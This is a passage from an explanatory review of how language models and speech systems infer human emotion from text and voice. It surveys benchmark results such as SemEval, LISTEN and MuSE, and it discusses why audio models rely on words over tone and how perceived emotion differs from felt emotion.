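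| What the system receives | Before the wording: happy / disappointed / relieved | After the wording: happy / disappointed / relieved |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 / 0.09 |
| Also that she applied for the job | 0.10 / 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.58 / 0.25 |
| Also that she dreaded being chosen | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.14 / 0.72 |

The most likely emotion changes twice although the message stays the same. A language model may not weigh the evidence this way, but it has the same limit. Without the earlier conversation, "happy" is the sensible answer.

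In psychology, appraisal theory holds that a person's emotion depends on how she evaluates an event, for example whether it helps or blocks her goals. Developers can ask a model to make that evaluation before it names an emotion. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* compared this kind of prompt with one that gave only the question and one that added the model's previous answers, using GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. GPT-3.5 did much better than chance at naming the likely emotion, but its accuracy depended on the prompt.

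### Words compared with vocal cues

A system can infer emotion from recorded speech by transcribing the audio and using only the transcript. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) compared this approach with a classifier that takes the audio as input. The recordings came from MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*, labeled with seven emotion categories.

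The lexical system transcribed each clip with Whisper and passed the transcript to DeBERTa, a text encoder similar to RoBERTa. The acoustic system used a large version of wav2vec 2.0. Combei froze both encoders, averaged each one's vectors over the clip and trained the same kind of small network on the averages. The measure was weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the emotion categories, weighting each category by its size, so common emotions count more than in macro-F1.

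On the test clips, the lexical system scored 51.5% and the acoustic system 49.3%. The best earlier acoustic system in Combei's comparison scored 48.9%. A 2.2-point lead on one dataset, without confidence intervals, is weak evidence that words are more informative than voice. The comparison also doesn't fully separate words from voice, because wav2vec 2.0's vectors contain some lexical information. Still, it shows that words alone can be about as useful as a strong speech encoder, even with an imperfect transcript.

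Transcription errors seem to matter more than the choice between words and sound. With the dataset's manual transcripts, the lexical approach reached 60.9%. Combei doesn't make clear whether this score comes from the same test clips, but if it does, automatic transcription lowered the score by about nine points, or roughly 15%. The clips average 3.59 seconds, so one wrong word can remove much of the evidence.

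Cleaning the audio first with a noise-removal network lowered scores on the development clips. DeBERTa's best score fell from 51.7% to 48.8%. The large wav2vec 2.0 model's best score fell from 48.9% to 46.6%, perhaps because the network removed sighs and other sounds that convey emotion. The network was originally trained to separate music, so software designed for emotional speech might do better.

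These results depend heavily on what people are saying. Sitcom writers put emotion into the lines, so the words may reveal more than those of ordinary conversation. By contrast, Combei notes that the lexical method cannot work on RAVDESS, where actors speak the same sentence with different emotions.

### Multilingual text benchmarks

The broadest recent test of emotion recognition in text was part of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which included more than 100,000 labelled texts in 32 languages. Teams had to decide whether each text expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise or disgust, and could choose several emotions or none.

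The labels record perceived emotion. Annotators rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average was above 0.5. With five annotators, ratings of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.4, so the emotion would count as absent. If one of the 1s were a 2, the average would be 0.6 and the emotion would count as present, even though three annotators rated it 0.

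The scores below are macro-F1. In the last column, teams could use labelled texts from other languages but not from the test language.

| Language | Organisers' RoBERTa baseline | Best entry | Best entry without labelled texts in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.855 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Russian | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| English | 0.708 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Swahili | 0.227 | 0.386 | 0.381 |
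| Emakhuwa (spoken in Mozambique) | 0.121 | 0.325 | 0.210 |

A team called Pai came first in 20 of the 28 languages in the main contest by combining the outputs of five language models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Labelled texts in the target language added little for Hindi, Russian and English, probably because the models had already learned from a lot of text in those languages.

Differences in the texts may explain part of the gap between languages. For Hindi, the organisers asked annotators to write emotional sentences on topics such as family. These probably express emotion more plainly than web comments do. For Emakhuwa, the organisers used news text because emotional social media posts were scarce. Consistency between annotators also varied, from about 60% to more than 90% on the organisers' measure.

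The English score of 0.823 is almost twice the best score in the Interspeech speech challenge, but the tasks were too different to show that emotion is easier to recognise in writing. A speech classifier had to pick one of eight categories, whereas the text systems made six separate yes-or-no decisions. The organisers of the text task also looked for texts rich in emotion. Muhammad and colleagues warn that systems trained on their data may be unreliable for individual texts.

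*SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to give valence and activation scores from 1 to 9 for each thing evaluated in a text. "The food was excellent but the waiter ignored us" would need a high valence score for the food and a low one for the waiter. A single score for the sentence would not show either opinion. The texts included restaurant reviews, company reports and political posts. Five annotators rated each item, and the organisers averaged their ratings. Yu and colleagues conclude that the task remains difficult, especially in languages with little training data.

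A system cannot always get around this by predicting an emotion word and converting it to a valence score. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) used English, Arabic and Spanish tweets that annotators had labelled separately for emotion and valence. The emotions ranked in a similar order by average valence in all three languages (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99). But some emotion labels indicated the valence of a particular tweet considerably more reliably than others; surprise, for example, can be pleasant or unpleasant.

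### Emotional-intelligence tests and actual users

Language models do well when a test describes a situation fully. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had developed for people. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. Their scores averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies of the tests.

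| Test | What the test-taker has to do | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Mostly name a person's likely emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the best response to a character's problem | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own situation | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to respond to someone else's emotion | 75% | 45% |

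Only STEU and GEMOK-Blends require test-takers to infer an emotion. The models led by 18 points on each, less than on the tests about handling emotions. One STEU question describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving a man's workplace and asks whether the man most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers are based on appraisal theory, which associates the end of something unpleasant with relief.

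The questions may have been in some of the models' training data, since the full STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends lists are available online. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models also scored 86% on the original GECo Regulation questions, which are under copyright and less widely available. ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests that were about as difficult for people, on average, as the originals. The exception was its version of GEMOK-Blends, where people chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct only 47% of the time, compared with 68% on the original. The new questions may have been harder, or some of ChatGPT-4's answers may have been wrong.

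A model can score high on these tests and still misjudge what its user feels, because the tests provide the relevant facts and ask about a typical person. GEMOK-Blends stories even describe bodily reactions, such as a woman's heart beating faster when her favourite singer comes on stage. A user may leave out the most important fact, as in the message about Sam, and may not react as most people would. If 70% of people in a situation feel disappointed, "disappointed" is the correct test answer but is wrong for the other 30%.

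Another 2026 competition came closer to testing this second ability, because the writers rated their own feelings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first overall among 25 teams at scoring individual texts. American service workers answered "How are you feeling?", some with a short essay and others with a list of feeling words. They then rated their valence from 0 to 4 and their activation from 0 to 2. The training data had 2,764 answers from 137 people.

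The winning system asked GPT-5 for an emotion word and converted it to valence and activation scores. These scores correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for activation, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a simple baseline. The system's average valence error was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and five other teams did better on valence. The writers had been asked directly about their feelings, and 48% of the training answers were lists of feeling words, so a system that has to infer emotion from a work request or a complaint will probably do worse.

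Explicit emotion words did not make the task easy. The winning system's valence correlation was slightly higher on essays alone (0.685) than on all the answers. *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Tee, 2026) combined RoBERTa with a list of words and their typical valence, activation and dominance. The list covered 72% of the words and word fragments in the texts. The system's average correlation was 0.547, above the baseline but below the 0.61 average of the winning system's two scores.

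Labelled examples from the same writer helped predict valence about as much as examples from other people. In development tests with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with freely available weights, 15 examples from the same writer gave a valence correlation of 0.647. Fifteen examples from other people gave 0.629 with one version of the prompt and 0.657 with another. Personal examples may have mattered more for activation, since Hryhoryeva and colleagues attribute much of the final system's high activation score to writers whose earlier answers were available.

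Text was even less useful for predicting how a writer's next rating would differ from the current one. On the test data, predictions from a baseline that used only the current valence rating had a correlation of 0.615 with the actual change. When the baseline also received the text, the correlation fell to 0.430. The winning forecasting system used no text. This is partly because of regression to the mean, since someone who has just given an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time, whatever they wrote.

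### Sarcasm, understatement and other people's words

Sarcasm reverses the apparent meaning of an emotion word. "Great, the site is down again" is fairly easy to recognise as sarcasm because the message also mentions an unpleasant event. "Great service, as always" is harder because a satisfied customer and one whose parcel has gone missing could both send it. Even a better language model could not tell them apart from the text alone, but the operator could solve this case by giving the system the delivery record.

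Benchmarks can hide such mistakes. If annotators also miss the sarcasm, they will label the text "joy", and a system that makes the same mistake will be marked correct.

Understatement shows whether a feeling is good or bad but hides how strong it is. Someone whose father has just died may write only that it has been "a bit of a rough week". A system could compensate by assuming people feel more than they write, but it would exaggerate the emotions of everyone who means "a bit" literally. Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that their models already tended to give scores that were too strong, so they instructed the models to choose the weakest score the text supported. This may make the scores more accurate on average, but it makes understatement harder to detect.

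Short messages can also leave out the event. "She said yes" could be about a marriage proposal or a manager's approval of redundancies. Earlier messages may show which, but they can also mislead. A customer who was angry ten minutes ago may have calmed down once the assistant fixed the problem, and a system that gives her earlier messages too much weight will keep treating her as angry.

Storing a system's own guesses may also make its later guesses less accurate. Hryhoryeva and colleagues tried replacing older examples in the prompt with the model's latest predictions. When the examples came from the same writer, the valence correlation fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.637, and the researchers suspect that errors accumulated. An assistant that saves "user is angry" and relies on it in later conversations could have the same problem.

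Finally, the emotion in a message may belong to someone other than the user. Suppose a woman pastes in a text from her brother, "I can't stand any of you any more", and asks for help writing a calm reply. The anger is his, and she may be worried or hurt. A language model can infer this if it receives her request and the quotation together. A classifier that scores each sentence separately would label the quotation "angry", and a system that applied that label to the user would respond to the wrong person's emotion. The same can happen with song lyrics, role-play and a novelist's dialogue.

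The 2025 benchmark doesn't test for this error. Its Algerian Arabic texts include sentences translated from Mohammed Dib's novel *La Grande Maison*, and a system scores well if it recognises the emotion readers attribute to the speaker of a sentence. A deployed assistant must also work out whether that speaker is its user.

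## Language models that hear the voice

Speech can reach a language model in two ways. In a transcription pipeline, a program such as Whisper turns the recording into text, and the language model receives only the text. An audio language model receives the sound itself. A speech encoder converts the recording into vectors, and a small network called a projector reshapes them to fit among the model's word vectors. The model then processes sound and text as one sequence.

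### What each design loses

A pipeline that transcribes speech for a language model discards the tone of voice and can introduce transcription errors. An operator can add a speech emotion classifier's label to the transcript, but those labels are often wrong for natural speech. But a pipeline works with any text model, and because the language model never receives the audio, an operator can be sure it doesn't infer emotion from voices.

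A model that takes audio directly receives the speaker's tone, but it can lose some of that information before it answers. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, measured this in two models with freely available weights, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiMo-Audio. They synthesised the same requests in a calm voice and a mildly frustrated one, and trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to tell the two voices apart using the models' internal vectors. Guessing would score 0.5. Probes on the middle of the audio encoder scored 0.67 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.69 for MiMo-Audio. MiMo-Audio then compresses the sound into a limited set of codes, and a probe on what its language model receives scored only 0.55. At the point of answering, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.61, and MiMo-Audio scored 0.54, which is no better than chance.

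A model may also give the words more weight than the tone because of how developers build it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* that most audio language models start as text models, which developers then fine-tune on paired speech and text. The text model has already learned much about how words relate to feelings, but nothing about how voices do. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) add in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* that much of the later training consists of transcription and other tasks that depend on words. The correct transcript of "Fine, do it your way" is the same in every tone, so ignoring the tone doesn't hurt a model's performance on such tasks.

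The Qwen-Omni and Baichuan-Omni models were built from text models, according to their developers. Google has not disclosed how it trained Gemini 2.5, so this explanation is less certain for Gemini.

If models favor words over voice because of their training, different training should help. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) added a small set of trainable weights to two open models and trained them on 219 hours of audio, with questions about how the recordings sounded. On questions about a recording as a whole, such as the speaker's identity or emotion, Gemma-4 12B's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 53.6%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rose from 56.7% to 69.5%. Average accuracy on questions that the words alone could answer changed by less than one point. The preference for words is therefore at least partly a result of training, and developers can reduce it without making the model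 worse at understanding what people say.

### The LISTEN benchmark

Chen and colleagues designed LISTEN to distinguish between what audio language models learn from a speaker's words and what they learn from tone. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion, in four conditions. The recordings average 3.5 seconds.

| Condition | Questions | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 3,428 | Neutral sentences that actors spoke in different emotional tones, from RAVDESS and similar corpora |
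| Matching words and tone | 3,155 | Acted and natural speech, from corpora such as IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and MELD |
| Conflicting words and tone | 381 | Sarcastic lines from television shows |
| No words | 975 | Laughs, sighs and similar sounds from IEMOCAP |

In the first three conditions, models received a transcript, a recording or both, and the correct answer could depend on which. For a sarcastic line, the correct answer was the emotion in the words if the model had only the transcript, and the emotion in the voice if it had the recording.

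Chen and colleagues compared the results with three kinds of guessing. Uniform guessing picks every emotion equally often, while majority guessing always picks the commonest label. The third baseline keeps the proportions of a model's own answers but assigns them to questions at random. Its expected accuracy is

expected accuracy = Σ_i p_i × q_i

where p_i is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and q_i is the share of correct answers that do. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 60% of the time and a quarter of the correct answers are "neutral". Those answers alone would earn it 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%, even if it never used the recordings.

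The table gives percentage accuracy from the transcript, the recording and both, in that order. The last column covers recordings only. Qwen3-Instruct, the sixth model, does not accept audio.

| | Neutral words | Matching | Conflicting | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 12.5 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 6.7 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Majority guessing | 100 / 16.9 / 16.9 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 26.5 | 39.0 / 39.0 / 39.0 | 32.6 |
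| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6 / 34.9 / 41.7 | 38.8 / 37.6 / 40.2 | 31.8 / 36.9 / 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 / 25.6 / 24.6 | 36.6 / 30.7 / 38.9 | 33.1 / 35.8 / 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 85.4 / 29.3 / 25.3 | 38.7 / 42.4 / 43.1 | 34.6 / 37.4 / 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85.4 / 34.0 / 19.8 | 36.4 / 36.6 / 38.6 | 34.0 / 38.5 / 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 81.2 / 16.5 / 15.2 | 31.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 31.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 22.7 |
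| Qwen3-Instruct | 66.6 / – / – | 33.5 / – / – | 38.0 / – / – | – |

The highest score in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 96.6% on neutral transcripts, is little evidence of the model's ability to recognise emotion. Every correct answer in that test was "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 100%. The third baseline is also 96.6% because it is the share of Gemini's answers that were "neutral".

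That tendency to answer "neutral" caused many errors when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged recordings of the same kind of sentence. It labelled 88% of the neutral recordings correctly, but it also called 43% of the angry ones and 55% of the sad ones neutral. Its overall accuracy of 34.9% was still well above uniform guessing (12.5%) and the third baseline (12.8%), so it did get some information from the tone.

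Adding a transcript to these recordings lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though the audio already contained the words. The share of angry recordings it recognised fell from 38% to 11%. The neutral text seems to have outweighed the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 41.7% with the transcript, so the drop does not happen in every audio language model.

When words and tone matched, most models did about as well with the transcript as with the recording, and having both helped only slightly. Each question offered at most ten emotions, so random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time. The 6.7% baseline for uniform guessing is too low because it assumes 15 options. The models still scored clearly above 10%.

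The results for sarcasm are weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6% when given both the recording and the transcript, compared with 39.0% for always guessing the most common label. With at most 381 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way, so this lead could be due to chance. Models given the recording often answered "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests they detected the sarcasm but not the emotion behind it. In one clip, a speaker irritably calls a party fantastic. The label was anger, but a model given both inputs answered "excitement".

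On laughs, sighs and other sounds, every model scored lower than it would have by always guessing the most common label. That is a demanding baseline, because a model can't know which label is most common in a dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.7%, above the third baseline of 9.3%, so it got a little information from the sounds. Some of the questions were also unfair. In one published example, the question is about the "literal meaning" of a recording that has no words, and "happiness" counts as wrong because the label is "excitement".

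### Tests of newer models

Three of the 2026 studies discussed here test the same weakness as LISTEN, though none reran its questions. Luo, Lu and Salam test it most directly, using eight models that include Gemini 3.8 Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The researchers took 353 tasks, such as science questions and mathematics problems, and had a language model write a frustrated version of each. A speech synthesiser produced both versions in a calm voice and a frustrated one, for a total of 1,412 recordings. The models had to ignore the content and label each voice "neutral" or "frustrated". As a check, the researchers also tested the models on strongly angry recordings from RAVDESS.

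| Model | Acted anger labelled "frustrated" | Frustrated voice with neutral words labelled "frustrated" | Increase in "frustrated" labels when the words were frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.7% | 0.8% | 71 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.0% | 1.1% | 75 points |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 95.8% | 1.6% | 62 points |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 94.8% | 1.7% | 64 points |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 100.0% | 0.5% | 66 points |
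| Muse Spark 1.3 | 20.8% | 0.0% | 70 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 72.6% | 0.0% | 41 points |
| MiMo-Audio | 96.9% | 3.1% | 65 points |

Most of these models can detect strong acted anger, even in a neutral sentence. This suggests that LISTEN's low scores for neutral words are partly out of date, although choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among eight. RAVDESS has also been public since 2018, so some developers may have used it in training.

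For mild frustration, the models relied almost entirely on the words, despite the instruction to ignore them. The frustration in the synthetic voice was subtle, but people could often hear it. Ten listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones "frustrated", and were right in 65.3% of their judgements. On the same excerpts, every model was right 48% to 50% of the time. Two of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, were also given both versions of a request together and had to choose the frustrated one. They were right 50% and 53% of the time, respectively.

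The study covers only one emotion, in English, from a single speech synthesiser, and people who are actually frustrated may sound different. The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on task accuracy for seven of the eight models. A developer could misread this as evidence that these assistants stay helpful when users are frustrated, when the models had not recognised the frustration.

Banerjee and colleagues did the closest follow-up on conflicting words and tone, testing six audio language models on 3,594 items they built in the style of LISTEN. Some items paired an angry voice with cheerful text, for example, or a woman's voice with text that said the speaker was a man. When voice and text conflicted, the models' answers followed the text in 78% of cases on average. The six models included Audex, a 2026 model with 30 billion parameters, but no Gemini or GPT models.

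Another of their results suggests that multiple-choice tests such as LISTEN may not show how a model behaves in conversation. The researchers blocked Qwen2-Audio from drawing directly on a false written claim about the speaker's gender as it generated its answer. Its free-form answers then followed the claim 38% of the time instead of always, but the block did not help when the model had to choose from a list. The result may differ for emotion.

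A good score on an emotion test doesn't show whether a model needed the sound. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate spoken replies, warns that this is true of its own emotion-understanding score. To test whether the sound matters, Peng and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy on a synthetic reading of the transcript from its accuracy on the original recording. They also measure how much accuracy improves when the model receives the recording as well as the transcript.

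On questions about a recording as a whole, the original recording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 27.7 points in the first comparison and 23.8 in the second. The average gains for 19 open models were 9.8 and 8.0 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore gets a lot of information from sound that a transcript couldn't provide. But these questions cover emotion along with other features, such as the speaker's identity and the number of speakers, so its gain for emotion alone may be smaller. In the study by Luo, Lu and Salam, the preview version of the same model missed nearly all of the mildly frustrated voices.

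LISTEN's results for laughs and sighs, and for words and tone that match, still rest on models from 2025.

### Choosing a reply that fits the tone

An assistant usually has to produce a suitable reply, and labelling the user's emotion correctly does not guarantee one. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether a model can at least recognise a suitable reply. They synthesised 189 neutrally worded remarks that a user might make, each in two emotional tones, such as anger and sadness, and prepared one suitable reply for each tone. The model heard one version of a remark and both replies, then chose a reply. Because the words are the same in both versions, a model that uses only the words will be right about half the time.

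In a second test, the model heard both versions and matched each to its reply. A third test used longer conversations in which the user becomes frustrated because the assistant fails at something. The words stay the same, but the user's voice changes at a different point depending on which failure upset them, and the reply has to address that failure. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in every test.

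| Model | One version | One version, with a prompt to attend to tone | Both versions, with the same prompt | Longer conversation, with a prompt to track changes in tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0% | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% |

The Gemini models did much better when they heard both versions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 65.3% with one version to 91.0% with both. Some improvement is expected, because two recordings contain more information than one. But signal detection theory, a standard model of such choices, would predict a rise to only about 71% if the model's only problem were noise in what it hears and it had no bias towards either reply.

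A likely reason for the rest is that Gemini can detect which of two versions is angrier but, given only one, doesn't classify it as angry enough to change the reply. A model that chooses the same reply for both versions scores exactly 50% in the first test, even if it could rank them perfectly by anger.

A real assistant hears a remark only once. An operator could give it earlier recordings of the same user for comparison, but the words would probably be different, which seems to make comparison harder. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) had models compare the speaking style of pairs of recordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when the words were the same, and all the models did far worse when the words differed.

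Miller and colleagues also looked for the step where models fail. They asked each model to name the user's emotion. In a separate test, they told it the emotion in writing and asked it to choose a reply. GPT-4o often failed to name the emotion. On remarks where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when it had to work from the recording. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model that labels emotions correctly will use them when it replies.

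On the longer conversations, every model scored between 47% and 55% when it heard only one version. Five people who tried a sample of these conversations were right 88% to 92% of the time. On single remarks, five people scored from 62% to 100%, so some remarks may have been ambiguous.

These tests used a synthetic voice for the user, but the models showed a very similar pattern of failures on recordings of human actors. The models also chose between two ready-made replies, and a model that can recognise the better reply might never write it unprompted.

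### Whether the model's own replies change

In *AEQ-Bench*, Luo, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models write their own replies. One part uses 109 sentences that actors recorded in amused, disgusted, angry and neutral tones. The model receives a recording and a short written description of the situation, which is the same for all four tones. For example, someone who says "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems" angrily may want sympathy, while someone who says it calmly may just be describing how they handle conflict.

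In another part, the recording stays the same and the written situation changes. GPT-5-mini scored each model from 1 to 6 on how much it tailored its replies to the different tones or situations.

| Model | Different tones | Different situations, television dialogue | Different situations, podcast and video speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 2.17 | 4.85 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.34 | 4.38 | 4.63 |
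| Qwen3-Omni | 2.77 | 5.14 | 5.02 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 3.08 | 5.15 | 4.95 |

All four models adapted much more to what they read about the situation than to how the speaker sounded. Part of this gap is reasonable, since a new situation often calls for different advice, while a new tone may call only for different wording. Even allowing for that, GPT-4o's 2.17 is low.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better reply. Qwen-Audio, an early model, scored 4.63 for different tones because it tended to analyse or describe the recording instead of talking to the user. Its replies scored only 2.48 out of 4 for naturalness.

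Sometimes a model's reply shows that it missed the speaker's tone. In *SpeechParaling-Bench*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave voice models everyday remarks in synthetic speech that conveyed an emotion, an attitude, the speaker's age or a sound such as laughter. They examined how the audio version of Gemini 2.5 Flash replied to 190 of these remarks in Chinese, and it failed on 67. In 43.3% of those failures, or about 15% of all the replies, the main problem was that it had ignored how the user spoke. One user said sarcastically that someone's work was "perfect", and Gemini replied that it was glad the user thought so.

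The other failures had different causes. When a user greeted an old friend with a laugh and invited them in, Gemini answered as if the user were talking to someone else. Other replies were too generic, or took a joke seriously. Better perception of tone would therefore have fixed fewer than half the failures. The figure comes from one model in one language, so it is not an estimate of how often voice assistants in general ignore tone.

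Telling a language model the user's emotion may not change its reply. *Sympatheia* (2026), which presents an emotionally adaptive voice assistant, tested several systems on neutral questions paired with a written statement of the user's emotion, such as "The user is angry." A common failure among the comparison systems was to give the same or almost the same reply whatever the stated emotion. Before paying for better emotion recognition, an operator can check for this failure by sending its assistant the same request with different stated emotions and comparing the replies.

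## What a speaker feels against what others hear

Most of the scores in the previous sections measure how closely a system's output matches the emotion that listeners or readers perceived, or that an actor was told to express. An assistant that adapts its replies to a user usually needs to know what the user feels, which can be quite different.

### Intended and perceived emotion

In the Italian corpus Emozionalmente, every clip of acted speech has a requested emotion and judgements from five listeners, so the two can be compared. Its download page, OpenSLR's *Emozionalmente*, describes the speakers as amateur actors who recorded 18 different sentences, generally on non-professional equipment.

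Giordano and colleagues counted how often listeners heard the emotion an actor was supposed to express. Individual judgements matched it 66.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven emotions. The most frequent answer among five listeners matched it for 79.1% of the clips, because the other four usually outvote one listener's odd answer. On a phone call, only one person is listening, so 66.4% is the better guide to how often they would recognise the intended emotion.

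The panel's answer matched the emotion the actor was asked to perform for 92% of the neutral clips but only 67% of the fearful ones. Listeners most often confused fear with sadness (217 clips), joy with surprise (202) and disgust with sadness (163). These counts can't show whether an amateur actor performed fear badly or the listeners misheard a good performance.

The number of votes behind a label makes a large difference:

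| Listeners who chose the winning emotion | Clips | Winning emotion matches the requested one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,792 | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,909 | 87.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,070 | 66.3% |
| 2 of 5, no tie | 416 | 48.1% |
| Tie for first place | 715 | 60.3% |

Poor recordings explain little of the disagreement. When Giordano and colleagues removed the judgements that came with a complaint about audio quality, a standard measure of agreement (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) rose only from 0.476 to 0.501.

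### What a single label loses

In Emozionalmente, at least 9,442 of the 34,510 judgements (27%) disagree with the clip's winning emotion, so keeping only that emotion discards them. This minimum counts one judgement for each clip with four winning votes, two for each clip with three, and three for each clip with fewer.

A 3–2 label also depends on who happened to be listening. Suppose that 60% of all possible listeners would hear joy in a clip and 40% would hear surprise. The probability that a random panel of five has a majority for surprise is

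0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.32

Almost a third of panels would therefore produce the opposite label. A classifier's output of "joy" would be scored as right or wrong depending on which panel the researchers recruited.

The models in the study also did worse on clips that divided listeners. Those trained on the winning labels matched 92% of the labels on unanimous test clips, but only 48% on ties and 44% on clips whose winner had two votes. Models trained on the vote shares agreed with the winning labels about as often (an average recall of 0.736, compared with 0.731), but their probabilities were much closer to the listeners' votes (a Brier score of 0.162, compared with 0.236). Such a system can report that joy and surprise are both plausible. Giordano and colleagues suggest that a service could then hold off on adapting, since acting on an overconfident guess may do more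 harm than waiting.

The best model identified the emotion actors were asked to express 82.5% of the time, more often than individual listeners or the panel. The comparison favors the model, because it was trained on 4,142 clips from the same corpus and the researchers chose the best configuration by its test score. A classifier can beat human listeners on an acted corpus by learning how actors carry out an instruction, so a higher score on such a test doesn't mean it is better at detecting feelings.

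### Felt emotion in natural speech

MuSE comes closer to measuring feelings, because the students in it rated their own valence and activation right after each monologue. El-Tawil and colleagues trained WavLM and two text encoders, Longformer and ModernBERT, on listeners' ratings from MSP-Podcast. They then tested the models on MuSE and IEMOCAP against listeners' ratings and the speakers' own. This is much like training a product on public recordings and then selling it to a call centre, where the speakers and the setting are also new to the model.

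The table gives the CCC for WavLM and Longformer. Its first row compares people with people.

| Comparison | MuSE, activation | MuSE, valence | IEMOCAP, activation | IEMOCAP, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners with speakers' self-reports | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| WavLM (sound) with listeners | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| WavLM with self-reports | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Longformer (text) with listeners | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
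| Longformer with self-reports | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

On MuSE, WavLM predicts moderately well how excited a student sounds (0.48) but hardly predicts how excited the student reports feeling (0.03). The first score is for segments of about 12 seconds and the second is for whole monologues of about two minutes, but that difference doesn't explain the drop. The score was still near zero when El-Tawil and colleagues gave every segment the self-report for its monologue (−0.05) and when they averaged WavLM's outputs over each monologue (−0.04).

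Activation has the clearest vocal cues, but in MuSE those cues did not predict the students' ratings of their own activation. A student may be agitated about an exam but speak in a quiet, even voice, or feel calm while telling a story energetically.

Human listeners did no better. Their average ratings of each monologue had a CCC with the students' own ratings of −0.18 for activation and 0.35 for valence. A model that reproduced the listeners' ratings perfectly would get the same scores, so imitating listeners more accurately would not help it predict felt activation. For valence, the models are close to the listeners. Longformer reached 0.32, and gpt-oss-20B, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, reached 0.34 from the transcript without any training for the task.

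A valence CCC of about 0.3 is of little use for judging one person. If the outputs had the same mean and spread as the self-reports, their typical error would be √(2 × 0.7), or 1.18, times that spread, by the formula in the section on speech classifiers. Always predicting the average self-report would be more accurate, with a typical error equal to the spread. Under the same assumptions as before, the outputs would rank about 60% of randomly chosen pairs of monologues correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

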